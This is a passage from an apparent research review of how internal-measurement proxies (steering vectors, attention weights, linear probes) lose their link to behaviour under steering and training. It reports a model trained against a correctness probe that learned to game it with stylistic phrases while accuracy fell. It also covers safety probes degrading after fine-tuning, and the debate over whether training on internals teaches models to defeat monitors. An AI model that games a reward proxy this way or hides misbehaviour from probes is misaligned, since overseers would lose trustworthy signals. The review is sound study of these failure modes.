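| Fixed push | 75 | 13 | 78 | 7 |
| Target | 77 | 16 | 75 | 4 |
| Mirror | 62 | 3 | 71 | 0 |

For both traits, the method that restored more of the trait also lowered accuracy more. A single trade-off curve, with each method at a different point, could explain all six results. On Qwen3.6-27B, the adaptive methods scored 77 and 78 for compassion, compared with 71 for the fixed push, with equal coherence. For honesty, the fixed push scored 80 and the adaptive methods scored 66 and 54.

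The adaptive methods can still leave text alone when it doesn't need correcting. But on Llama, ordinary exam questions often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the target method pushed them too and MMLU accuracy dropped. The adaptive methods also led to less repetition in long conversations than the fixed push did. These benefits are good reasons to use them, but they mostly show that the methods avoid unnecessary pushes, and give little evidence about whether a token can withstand a stronger one.

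Other changes may move the limit. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, discouraging repetition and sampling less randomly made the answers more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower. Holding the feature at a fixed value, instead of adding to it, increased mentions without harming the other ratings. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths. For a vegan persona, vectors from small sets peaked at lower strengths, while those from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose.

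Less noise in the vector would explain this, since steering amplifies noise along with the signal. But the average difference between positive and negative examples also shrank as the number of examples grew. If the researchers didn't rescale the vectors, each unit of strength produced a smaller push, so part of the shift came only from the change in scale.

Comparing methods by their strength settings can therefore mislead. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead adjusts each method's strength until all reach the same coherence, then compares how strongly the trait appears. A method that produces more of the trait at equal coherence has a better trade-off between the two. This comparison would still miss losses like those on MMLU and under jailbreaks, which occurred while the writing remained fluent.

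## Attention as predictor, control and training target

Attention is a good case for comparing the explanations because researchers have used it to predict behavior, to control behavior and as a training target. It is appealing as a proxy because each attention weight belongs to a particular word or image patch, so people can check whether a model attended to the part of the input that mattered.

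### Why a large weight can have little influence

The effect of an attention weight depends on the content of the token it belongs to. A token i with weight aᵢ and content represented by the value vector vᵢ adds aᵢvᵢ to the output of an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side in each layer). For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

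Suppose a researcher raises the attention mass m on the instructions in a prompt. Because the weights sum to one, the head's output is

m·v_inst + (1 − m)·v_rest,

where v_inst and v_rest are the average value vectors of the instructions and of everything else, weighted by attention. If the weights within each group keep their proportions, the output changes at the rate v_inst − v_rest. When the two averages are similar, even a large shift in attention does almost nothing. When they differ, the head gains content from the instructions and loses content from the rest of the prompt.

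A change in one head's output may also not affect the answer, because later layers may not use that output, or may get the same information from another head or from a token that picked it up earlier. In *PlaM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) blocked the later layers of five vision-language models from attending to the image. Beyond a certain depth, this reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because earlier layers had already copied the necessary image information into the text tokens.

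In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that the attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one example at a time, without retraining the model, and that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Both papers were about explaining individual predictions. Attention can be a useful proxy without explaining them, as long as more attention to the right tokens correlates with better behavior.

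### Attention mass and a robot's success

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied world action models in *Beyond Linear Decodability*. These models control a robot by predicting both its movements and how the scene will change, and they often fail to follow new instructions. If the training data always paired a scene with picking up the red cup, the robot may pick up the red cup even when told to pick up the green one.

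The researchers gave one such model, OpenWAM, simulated scenes in which the robot could grasp any of several objects. They picked out the words that appeared in only one of a scene's instructions, such as the name of the object to grasp. They measured the attention mass on those words from 80 patches of the camera image, averaged over all 30 layers and all 24 heads in each. The robot attempted each instruction 20 times.

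Across 24 instructions and two versions of the model, attention mass had a rank correlation of −0.010 with the success rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.250 to 0.212, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible. A probe that read the instructed target from the activations had a correlation of 0.52 with the success rate on a slightly larger set of instructions, but much of that came from the difference between the two versions. Within each version, the correlation was about 0.3 and its confidence interval included zero.

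Training for instruction following did not change attention mass in a consistent direction either. Ji and colleagues trained the more successful version on demonstrations in which the same scene called for different actions. Success rose from 11.1% to 47.8%, but attention mass on the distinguishing words hardly changed (1.006 times its earlier value). A longer run on more demonstrations reduced the mass by 21%, although the target was then much easier to decode with probes than before training. A third version was trained so that a linear probe could pick out the target. On a different set of tasks, its attention mass rose by 17% and its success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

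Where the attention came from changed more consistently. Before training, patches showing the target object gave the distinguishing words about 1% more attention than patches showing other objects. The difference grew to about 7% after the short run on demonstrations, and from 3% to 27% with the probe-based training. But even this measure, which rose as the model improved, did not predict which instructions the robot would follow. Averaged over ten early layers, it had a correlation of only −0.021 with success on individual instructions.

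Ji and colleagues propose that two signals compete inside the model, one for the object named in the instruction and one for the object that training has associated with the scene. In one layer, the probe-based training roughly quadrupled the instruction signal, while attention mass rose by only 17%. This suggests that the content carried by attention changed more than the attention weights did, although other parts of the network could also have strengthened the signal. Amplifying the instruction signal directly, without training, raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%.

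None of the four explanations of decoupling accounts for the weak correlation, because they all require a proxy that predicts success at first, and this one never clearly did. The averages could still hide a few attention heads that matter. Ji and colleagues caution that they compared models without changing attention alone, so their results don't show that redirecting attention would be ineffective.

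### Forcing attention onto instructions

Attention can affect what a language model writes. DIRECTER, a method from Kang and Kim's *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), changes attention weights but not the value vectors. The model compares each token's key vector with the current token's query vector to get an attention score s, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens by a factor α, so their scores become αs.

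Raising this factor, α, soon stops having much effect. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, all with a score of 1, and one of them is an instruction. The instruction's attention weight is 0.10 at α = 1, 0.23 at α = 2, 0.86 at α = 5 and 0.999 at α = 10, which is almost the maximum of 1. Kang and Kim found that the model's internal representations shifted almost at once as α rose and then stopped changing. Accuracy was stable for any α from 10 to 100,000. The representations shifted smoothly when they applied the scaling to more and more layers instead, so they set α to 100 and used the number of layers to control the strength.

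The formula also implies that scaling can reduce attention to an instruction, since multiplying a negative token score by 100 pushes that token's weight toward zero. A large α therefore makes many heads attend to the instructions almost completely or hardly at all, rather than increasing attention mass generally.

DIRECTER limits the damage with a rejection step. For each new token, it first scales the keys in every layer and compares the resulting prediction with the model's ordinary one. It accepts the steered model's top choice only if the ordinary model gives that token at least half the probability it gives its own top choice. For example, if the ordinary model's top choice has a probability of 0.5, the steered choice must have a probability of at least 0.25 under the ordinary model. After a rejection, DIRECTER halves the number of scaled layers, keeping those with the largest effect,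 and tries again. If every attempt fails, it uses the ordinary prediction.

Kang and Kim compared DIRECTER with two earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In selected heads, PASTA reduces attention to everything except the instructions. SpotLight keeps the instructions' share of attention near a chosen target. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction, along with results on math problems that required a particular output format. IFEval is a test whose instructions can be checked automatically.

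| Method | IFEval | Correct format | Correct math |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, recommended setting | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, weaker setting | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, 30% target | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

Of the results here, SpotLight's come closest to testing attention mass itself across a range of strengths. A target of 10% improved instruction following slightly, while 30% made it much worse than no steering. However, Kang and Kim wrote their own version of SpotLight because the original code wasn't public, and they chose the 10% target using IFEval scores, which favors that setting on the same test.

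On the math problems, SpotLight with the 30% target produced the right format 98.8% of the time but solved fewer than half as many problems as the unsteered model. The added attention to the formatting instructions probably left less for the problem itself, since misformatted answers were too rare to explain the drop.

Without the rejection step, DIRECTER's own scaling had the same weakness. At a fixed strength, scaling one or two layers helped a little, but scaling more led to a steep decline. Adding the rejection step to PASTA and SpotLight also recovered much of what they had lost at their recommended settings. The step avoids strong steering where the result is implausible under the ordinary model, but it doesn't make strong steering safe.

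Some of DIRECTER's benefit may have little to do with instructions. Its average IFEval accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 77.5% without steering. Scaling randomly chosen prompt tokens raised accuracy to 79.2%, about 40% of DIRECTER's gain, although the random result varied by about a point between runs.

The range explanation fits these results well. Attention to the instructions affects behavior, and a moderate increase helps, but a larger one takes too much attention away from the task. Total attention is fixed, so giving more to one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest, much as raising the probability of one next word lowers that of others.

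### Training attention toward the relevant part of an image

Training could avoid this problem, since the rest of the network can adjust as attention changes. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, added an attention loss to the ordinary training of vision-language models:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ).

P is a target map that puts most of its weight on the relevant image patches, such as those where two lines cross. Qᵢ is the share of image attention that the last token of the answer gives to patch i. The loss averages the sum over layers and is smallest when Q matches P. Because Q adds up to one over the image, the loss affects where attention falls within the image, but not how much attention the image gets overall.

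The attention loss improved accuracy on every task they tried. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Say whether two nodes connect | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Locate a red square in a grid | 6.1 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Point to an object in a photo | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |

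On RefCOCO, a standard test of finding described objects in photos, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was less than one point.

Some of this improvement did not require better attention. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on line crossings by 15 points, yet the patches with crossings still received less attention than the average patch. Those patches received more attention than average only after training with the attention loss.

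The target maps also gave the model extra information on some tasks. For line crossings, the correct answer is a number, while the map also marks where the crossings are. A model might have learned as much from the same locations supplied in another form. But extra information can't explain all of the gains, because the grid task had the largest gain of the four, and its map marks the same square as the answer.

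Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also varied λ, the weight on the attention loss. Accuracy on line crossings rose from 67.0% at λ = 0.25 to 70.2% at λ = 1, then fell to 67.8% at λ = 1.5. The test set had only about 240 images, so the fall amounts to about six answers and is weak evidence of the familiar peak. They also didn't report how closely attention matched the maps at each value of λ, so we can't tell whether the proxy kept improving while accuracy fell.

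### Rewarding attention only when the answer is right

In *GRIT*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) used attention in reinforcement learning for models that reason about text in images, such as tables and charts. They found that such models often reach the right answer after misreading the image. On tasks with a lot of text and several reasoning steps, 35.3% of correct answers contained a misreading. The misread tokens gave less attention to the image on average, and that attention was more spread out.

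GRIT uses attention in two ways. First, within each correct answer, it finds the half of the tokens with the least attention to the image, then takes the half of those whose attention is most spread out. Apart from punctuation and similar tokens, these get no credit for the correct answer during training. Second, GRIT gives each whole answer an attention score,

log(average attention mass on the image) − log(average spread).

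Each answer's attention reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how its score compares with the average for a group of 16 answers to the same question. An answer one standard deviation above the average earns 0.73, and an answer one standard deviation below earns 0.27. Wrong answers earn no attention reward, a safeguard that researchers have also used with rewards from probes. Correctness and proper formatting are worth one point each.

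The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two tests of reasoning about text in images.

| Training | OCR-Reasoning | GRIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 66.0 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 19.55 | 64.7 |
| Same, with credit withheld from some tokens | 24.04 | 74.9 |
| Same, with the attention reward added | 25.54 | 77.7 |

The attention reward added 1.50 and 2.8 points, about a quarter of GRIT's total gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. The rest came from withholding credit, which uses attention to choose what to learn from without rewarding the model for higher attention. Withholding credit from random tokens gave 19.46% and 62.4%, slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the choice of tokens did matter. Withholding it from the tokens GRIT would have kept gave 17.49% and 59.0%, but this comparison is less fair because it discards roughly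 three times as many tokens.

Cho and colleagues report no test of the attention reward without the correctness condition, but the reward values suggest what the condition does. Without it, a correct answer would still always earn more than a wrong one with the same formatting, because correctness is worth a full point and the attention reward is always less than one. The gap could become very small, though, and when all 16 answers were wrong, training would reinforce whichever had the highest attention scores.

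The condition leaves a similar loophole when all 16 answers are right. If their formatting is also equally good, attention alone determines which answers training reinforces. The algorithm rescales rewards within each group, so these differences in attention have their full effect on training. On these questions, a model could in principle learn to concentrate its attention without reading any better.

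There is no sign that this happened. With the full method, the share of reasoning steps that were faithful to the source text rose from 77.6% to 83.5%, after a penalty for unsupported claims. But that rise combines the effects of the reward and the withheld credit, and Cho and colleagues tried only one weight for the reward. Neither their study nor Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's clearly reached the point where the proxy stops tracking behavior, so they give little basis for choosing an explanation for failures under training.

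### When attention and accuracy move together

In two other studies, researchers modified a model and found that attention and accuracy changed together. In *PlaM*, Wang and colleagues mixed weights from the original text-only model into the later layers of vision-language models. Accuracy improved, and attention became more concentrated on the relevant parts of the image. They conclude that better attention produced the gains.

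But they mixed in the weights that determine the content of value vectors as well as those that determine attention, so either could have helped. They also changed the layers where blocking attention to the image had reduced accuracy only slightly, so better attention there is a less obvious cause. LLaVA-v1.5-7B gained 0.3 to 1.9 points on the tests scored as percentages. They generally reported the best settings for each model and task, so part of the gain may come from choosing settings that scored well by chance.

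In *Decoupling What from Where*, Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026) trained a small model to predict where on a phone screen a user would touch. One version also received the type of action, such as a click or a scroll. When they supplied the wrong type, the share of predictions close to the target fell from 27.5% to 5.4%. In one layer of a single trained model, attention from the token that predicts the vertical position changed along with accuracy, but the change in action type could have affected each independently. They also report that an earlier attention measurement had misled them into thinking the model could perform as well without the action type. That measurement came from a single training run and was too small to support the conclusion.

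### Separating attention from content

No single study here measures attention as a predictor, changes it alone and trains on it, all in the same model. The models from Ji and colleagues would be a good place to start, because one version follows instructions far more often than the other. Researchers could run each version with the other's attention weights. If success depended mainly on which attention weights the model used, attention would be the cause of the improvement. If it depended mainly on the rest of the network, the cause would be the content that attention moves or how later layers use it.

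Swapping all the weights at once could push the activations outside their normal range, so the experiment should swap the weights gradually and measure success at each step. The comparable training experiment would vary the size of GRIT's attention reward, with and without the correctness condition, and track both attention scores and misreadings. If the two decoupled, attention scores would keep rising after the number of misreadings had stopped falling.

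## The drift explanation: training changes what a measurement reads

According to the drift explanation, training makes proxies fail by changing what a given score means. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a model's activations in the form a probe was fitted to. Selection and steering don't change the weights, so drift can't explain failures under those methods.

A model's outputs don't determine its activations. Suppose one layer passes its activations h to the next only through a matrix W. Training could replace h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and W with WA⁻¹. The next layer would receive the same input, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, so the model would behave identically. But a frozen probe with weights w would now compute w · Ah instead of w · h, and its scores could change completely. Real training is unlikely to make such an exact swap, but partial swaps don't increase the loss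 when the training objective depends only on outputs.

The representation can move to a direction the frozen probe doesn't measure, even though the information is still in the model. The information can disappear, in which case a refitted probe fails too. Or the model can learn outputs that raise the score, such as answering everything in a confident style that used to accompany right answers. The first two changes can happen in any training, but only training that rewards the score teaches a model to produce outputs because they score highly.

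### Drift when nobody trains on the probe

The developers of Olmo-3-7B trained one version of it to write code by reinforcement learning, and released checkpoints from during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used these checkpoints to track a probe unrelated to the reward. Each prompt listed pairs of words, added distracting text and asked for the partner of one word. The probe had to pick the right partner from 25 candidates, using only the model's activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the probe's accuracy rather than its AUROC. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the probe picked correctly, which would be 0.04 by guessing.

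The score of a probe fitted to the starting model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The frozen probe therefore fitted the later checkpoints less well, even though training did not target it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing the 7.8 points between the two final values to movement and the refitted probe's 7.2-point decline to lost information. A refitted linear probe can miss information that is still present but harder to read, and it can also pick up new correlates that the starting model lacked. Their other measurement with a refitted probe on the same training run showed no clear trend.

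Noise may partly explain drift. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed almost the same for orders of magnitude more steps before beginning to degrade.

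Luo and colleagues found that the change in behavior took a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The change in representations took a number proportional to 1/η², as one would expect if noise caused this slow drift. When updates all push the same way, t of them move the weights a distance proportional to ηt, so covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. When updates push in random directions, they mostly cancel and the distance grows like η√t, so covering the same distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Penalizing distance from the original weights delayed or prevented the slow drift.

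Drift can also follow ordinary fine-tuning. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze safety probes on two models, updated the models in routine ways and retested the probes, making 2,520 comparisons. Some updates were quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

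| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70. The loss in AUROC depended as much on the property being probed as on the fine-tuning update. Probes for private information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons, while probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording lost that much in only 8%.

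Most of this loss occurred because the representation had moved. In 42 cases that Duan checked, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also ran the same unlabeled prompts through both versions of a model, learned a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. All 111 probes that needed repair regained at least half of their loss, which was Duan's lenient threshold for success, and the typical repair was close to complete.

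Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, produced both movement and loss. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but a map like Duan's restored them in all nine cases. Rotating the activations reversed about half of the probes' drop in performance, and reversing the rest required stretching the activations as well. Loss came from a different training objective, which pulled each activation toward an imperfect reconstruction of itself. Freshly trained probes then did worse too, but the model predicted text as well as before, so a test of ordinary performance would have missed the loss.

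### Why some probes survive

Large changes in a representation don't always harm a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. In the successors, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but no probe's AUROC fell by more than 0.015. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out prompts from the training collection, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from a separate collection.

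A simple model suggests how much harm to expect. If scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow normal curves whose means are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two classes form equal round clouds, rotating the direction between them by an angle θ reduces the separation the probe sees to d cos θ. A rotation of 35 degrees would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.85, and one of 60 degrees would lower it to about 0.74.

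On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The successors' activations also separated the two classes slightly better than the base models' did, which offset some of the harm.

However, AUROC doesn't measure how many harmless requests a probe flags at a given threshold. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. If training adds the same amount to every score, more prompts cross the threshold, but the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC.

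The results of Tsatsos and Duan conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, and Duan's most stable probes used the same set. The position at which a probe reads activations may matter too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) moved probes between base models and their post-trained versions in six model families, using German texts written by people or by AI. When the probes read activations at the text itself, moving them reduced d by 0.15 or less on average. When they read the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, d fell by an average of between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper layers.

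Many of the text probes were already at the highest measurable score, so small losses could have gone unnoticed. But the loss was also small for short chat messages, where scores were low enough for a decline to show. At the last position, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than the base model's own probes on at least one set of texts in four of the six families. Some information there had evidently disappeared or become harder to read. Duan read the last token of a chat prompt, the kind of position where Laubrock found the most change, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the request.

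### When only the behavior changes

A probe can also keep detecting a property accurately while training changes how the model uses it. Laubrock asked models whether each text came from a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two well, but the models' answers were often near chance, and some models were more inclined to answer "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering their d by 0.34.

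Post-training had the opposite effect for negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In every model, probes classified these statements as true or false almost perfectly, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. A high truth score was therefore a poor predictor of those models' answers before post-training and a good one afterward, although the probes' accuracy stayed about the same.

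Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. This improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, while probes at the text positions hardly changed. The same pattern appeared early in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, where the models stopped using the deleted rules long before their representations of those rules changed.

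Undirected drift can push a score up or down, so it does not by itself explain decoupling, in which the proxy keeps rising. Training that rewards the score favors changes that raise it, including changes that leave the behavior as it was. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model can learn to keep an unwanted behavior that a frozen probe no longer flags, but that training on continually updated probes did improve behavior.

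### A probe that could pick right answers

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, gives the most complete account of one probe in several uses. Yeung and Ramaswamy studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on Countdown puzzles, where the model must write an equation that uses each of three or four given numbers once and equals a target. A program can check the answer exactly, so the researchers always knew when the probe was wrong.

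They started with a model fine-tuned on example solutions and trained it for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with the exact check as the reward. A linear probe then used the activations at the marker that ends the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer that followed would be right. Its AUROC was 0.982, up from 0.912 for a probe on the model before reinforcement learning, so training for correct answers had made correctness easier to read from the activations. A probe fitted before this training still had an AUROC of 0.953 afterwards, which shows that the training had caused little drift.

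Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, so the probe could rank answers to the same puzzle, not just separate easy puzzles from hard ones. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles with the highest scores, it got 98% right. The model often wrote several answers in one response, and choosing among them with the probe raised accuracy from 57.4% to 66.1%, close to the 67.1% that a perfect choice would have given.

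In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, the AUROC was 0.974 and best-of-16 gained 8.6 points. The steering and reward experiments below used only the smaller model.

Steering along the probe's direction was not measurably better than steering in a random direction. At three strengths, accuracy was 7.2 points lower, 2.1 higher and 3.1 lower than with the random direction. Each comparison used only 97 partly written responses, so the margin of error was about 14 points and a moderate gain or loss could have gone undetected. The result fits the correlation explanation but doesn't establish that the probe's direction had no effect.

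### Rewarding the probe's score

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's estimate that the answer was right as the reward, in place of the exact check. They ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning starting from the model already trained on correct answers (the stronger model) and, separately, 100 steps from the model before that training (the weaker model). They kept recording the exact check.

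| Starting model | Probe score | Exact-check score in training | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Weaker | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

Yeung and Ramaswamy summarize the damage as losses of 25 and 22 points, but these come from different measures. The stronger model's exact-check score fell 25 points during training. The weaker model's accuracy on held-out puzzles, counting only the first answer in each response, fell 22 points. The stronger model lost 31 points on that measure. The exact check also gives 0.1 for a wrong but readable equation, so a score of 0.17 could reflect very few right answers.

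For the stronger model, the two scores stayed fairly close for about 30 steps before the probe score rose sharply and the exact-check score fell. For the weaker model, they separated almost at once. Neither run had an early period of clear improvement.

The weaker model had learned to write in a particular style. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stylistic marker in each response, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and verification phrases such as "this works". The probe's training examples came from the model originally trained on correct answers. That model's responses averaged 2.0 markers, and the marker count had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the weaker model trained on the probe's score, its responses averaged 4.3 markers, every response had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered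 (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

This would explain why the same probe helped with selection. Only 12.5% of the original model's wrong responses had three or more markers, so choosing among its responses rarely rewarded style alone. After training on the score, all wrong responses had at least three. The correlation would have shrunk somewhat anyway, because the number of markers varied less and few answers were right. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't vary the style while holding the arithmetic fixed, so they haven't shown which markers the probe responded to. The stronger model exploited the probe differently, by writing many answers in each response.

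Here, the model mainly learned to produce outputs that raised the score. The representation may have changed too, since the probe read activations from a copy of the model that the researchers regularly replaced with the latest version. A probe refitted to the resulting models would have helped measure this, but they report none. The correlation explanation also fits, because the style accompanies correct arithmetic without producing it. Drift adds that the relationship weakened over time, with the style going from weak evidence of a right answer before training to almost none afterwards.

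### A direction that may have become causal

Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the steering test on the stronger model after it was trained with the probe's score as a reward. At one steering strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random one. As a control, they steered with the direction of a different probe, which also predicted correctness but was not used in the reward. Accuracy with that direction was 1.5 percentage points lower than with a random one. They conclude that training had turned the rewarded direction into a partial cause of correct answers.

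The evidence for this is weak. The model's accuracy was 23.7% without steering, so the probe's direction added only 1.6 points, and most of its advantage over the random direction came from the random direction lowering accuracy. The random direction in the control test gave 25.8% on the same model at the same strength, so the two random results differ by more than the effect. With about 100 responses per condition, the margin of error is around 11 points. At a higher strength, the probe's direction did worse than random.

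### Designs that keep the exact check

Yeung and Ramaswamy proposed three ways to use the probe in training with less risk, and ran two of them. One multiplied the probe's score by the exact check, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. Held-out accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on the exact check alone, but the gain could be due to chance when the analysis counts one response per puzzle. Right answers with higher probe scores still earn more than other right answers, much as they do under GRIT's attention reward, so style can still affect the reward somewhat.

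In their other design, the model sampled eight responses to each puzzle and trained only on the four with the highest probe scores, with the exact check still as the reward. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not clearly better. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as committing early to one answer, but an average of 0.91 also means at least 9% of responses contained no answer.

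The third design exists only as code. Reinforcement learning usually compares a response's reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same puzzle. Yeung and Ramaswamy would replace that baseline with the other responses' average probe score. A response's own probe score doesn't affect its baseline, so training wouldn't reward a higher score. On average, the updates would point in the same direction as with the usual baseline, and the probe could at most make them less noisy.

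All three designs need an exact check of every answer, which many tasks don't have.

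## Whether internal measurements should be used in training

When nobody can check every answer exactly, a probe may be the only practical source of reward. Researchers disagree about whether to train on probes, because they also want to use them to inspect the finished model, and training on a probe may make it unreliable for that purpose.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the objection its usual name, "the most forbidden technique", in 2025. On this view, developers may train a model on its final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any tool that reveals the method. Developers use such tools to detect misbehavior, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop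 ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about ordinary language models.

The dispute intensified in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire proposed using its tools to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. Its co-founder Thomas McGrath described the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Satya Benson replied in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it, and asked whether the company was managing that risk. One commenter thought the plan might be different because Goodfire would split each training update into parts with recognizable meanings and choose which to apply. Another answered that this helps only if someone can interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the pressure goes into the parts that nobody understands.

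Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), but did not claim that developers should use the methods on frontier models. Every training signal is a proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behavior but forbid training on internals. Nobody has established the facts that would determine which of them is safe. Measurements of internals might also capture goals that are hard to define from outputs, such as a model doing the right thing for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching.

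A commenter objected that after training on behavior, a developer can still check the reasoning a model writes before answering, and then its activations. But if the developer trains on activations and the bad behavior disappears, the model may have improved or the evidence may have become unreadable, and the developer has nothing else to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many things, so one tool may work after another has failed. Nanda also doubts that checking internals is as valuable as its defenders assume, since no existing lie detector for models seems trustworthy.

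The commenter also expects AI companies to use any helpful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehavior. Nanda thinks testing for this is easy and a high priority, and expects companies to adopt the methods slowly because they would complicate training software. Another commenter estimated that the software changes would take a few days.

Goodfire has a financial stake in this research. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, reports that the company announced this line of research along with a $150 million investment at a $1.25 billion valuation. One critic couldn't see how Goodfire would make profits on that scale except by helping to train frontier models. Nanda doubted that this was the plan, partly because there are only about five potential customers. McGrath wrote that the methods would need extensive testing before anyone used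 them in a frontier training run.

### Four designs

Nanda distinguishes four ways of using internals in training. One is to add the probe's score s(h) to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · s(h).

Training then computes how each of the model's weights affects the score. For a linear probe with weights w, each update pushes the activations in the direction −w, and λ sets the strength of the push.

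The score can instead be used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training then uses only the scores of the model's outputs, and better outputs have to be found by trial and error. Nanda finds this less worrying, but one commenter expects it to be worse. The commenter thinks training on gradients through a probe would make only that probe unreliable, while reinforcement learning might teach the model something that defeats many probes.

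Researchers can also alter the activations while the model trains, by adding a steering vector or deleting a direction, without putting any score in the objective. With any of these designs, they can regularly refit the probe. Nanda expects refitting to make training more effective but also to do the most damage, because it puts pressure on "the property of being probeable" and not just on one fixed probe.

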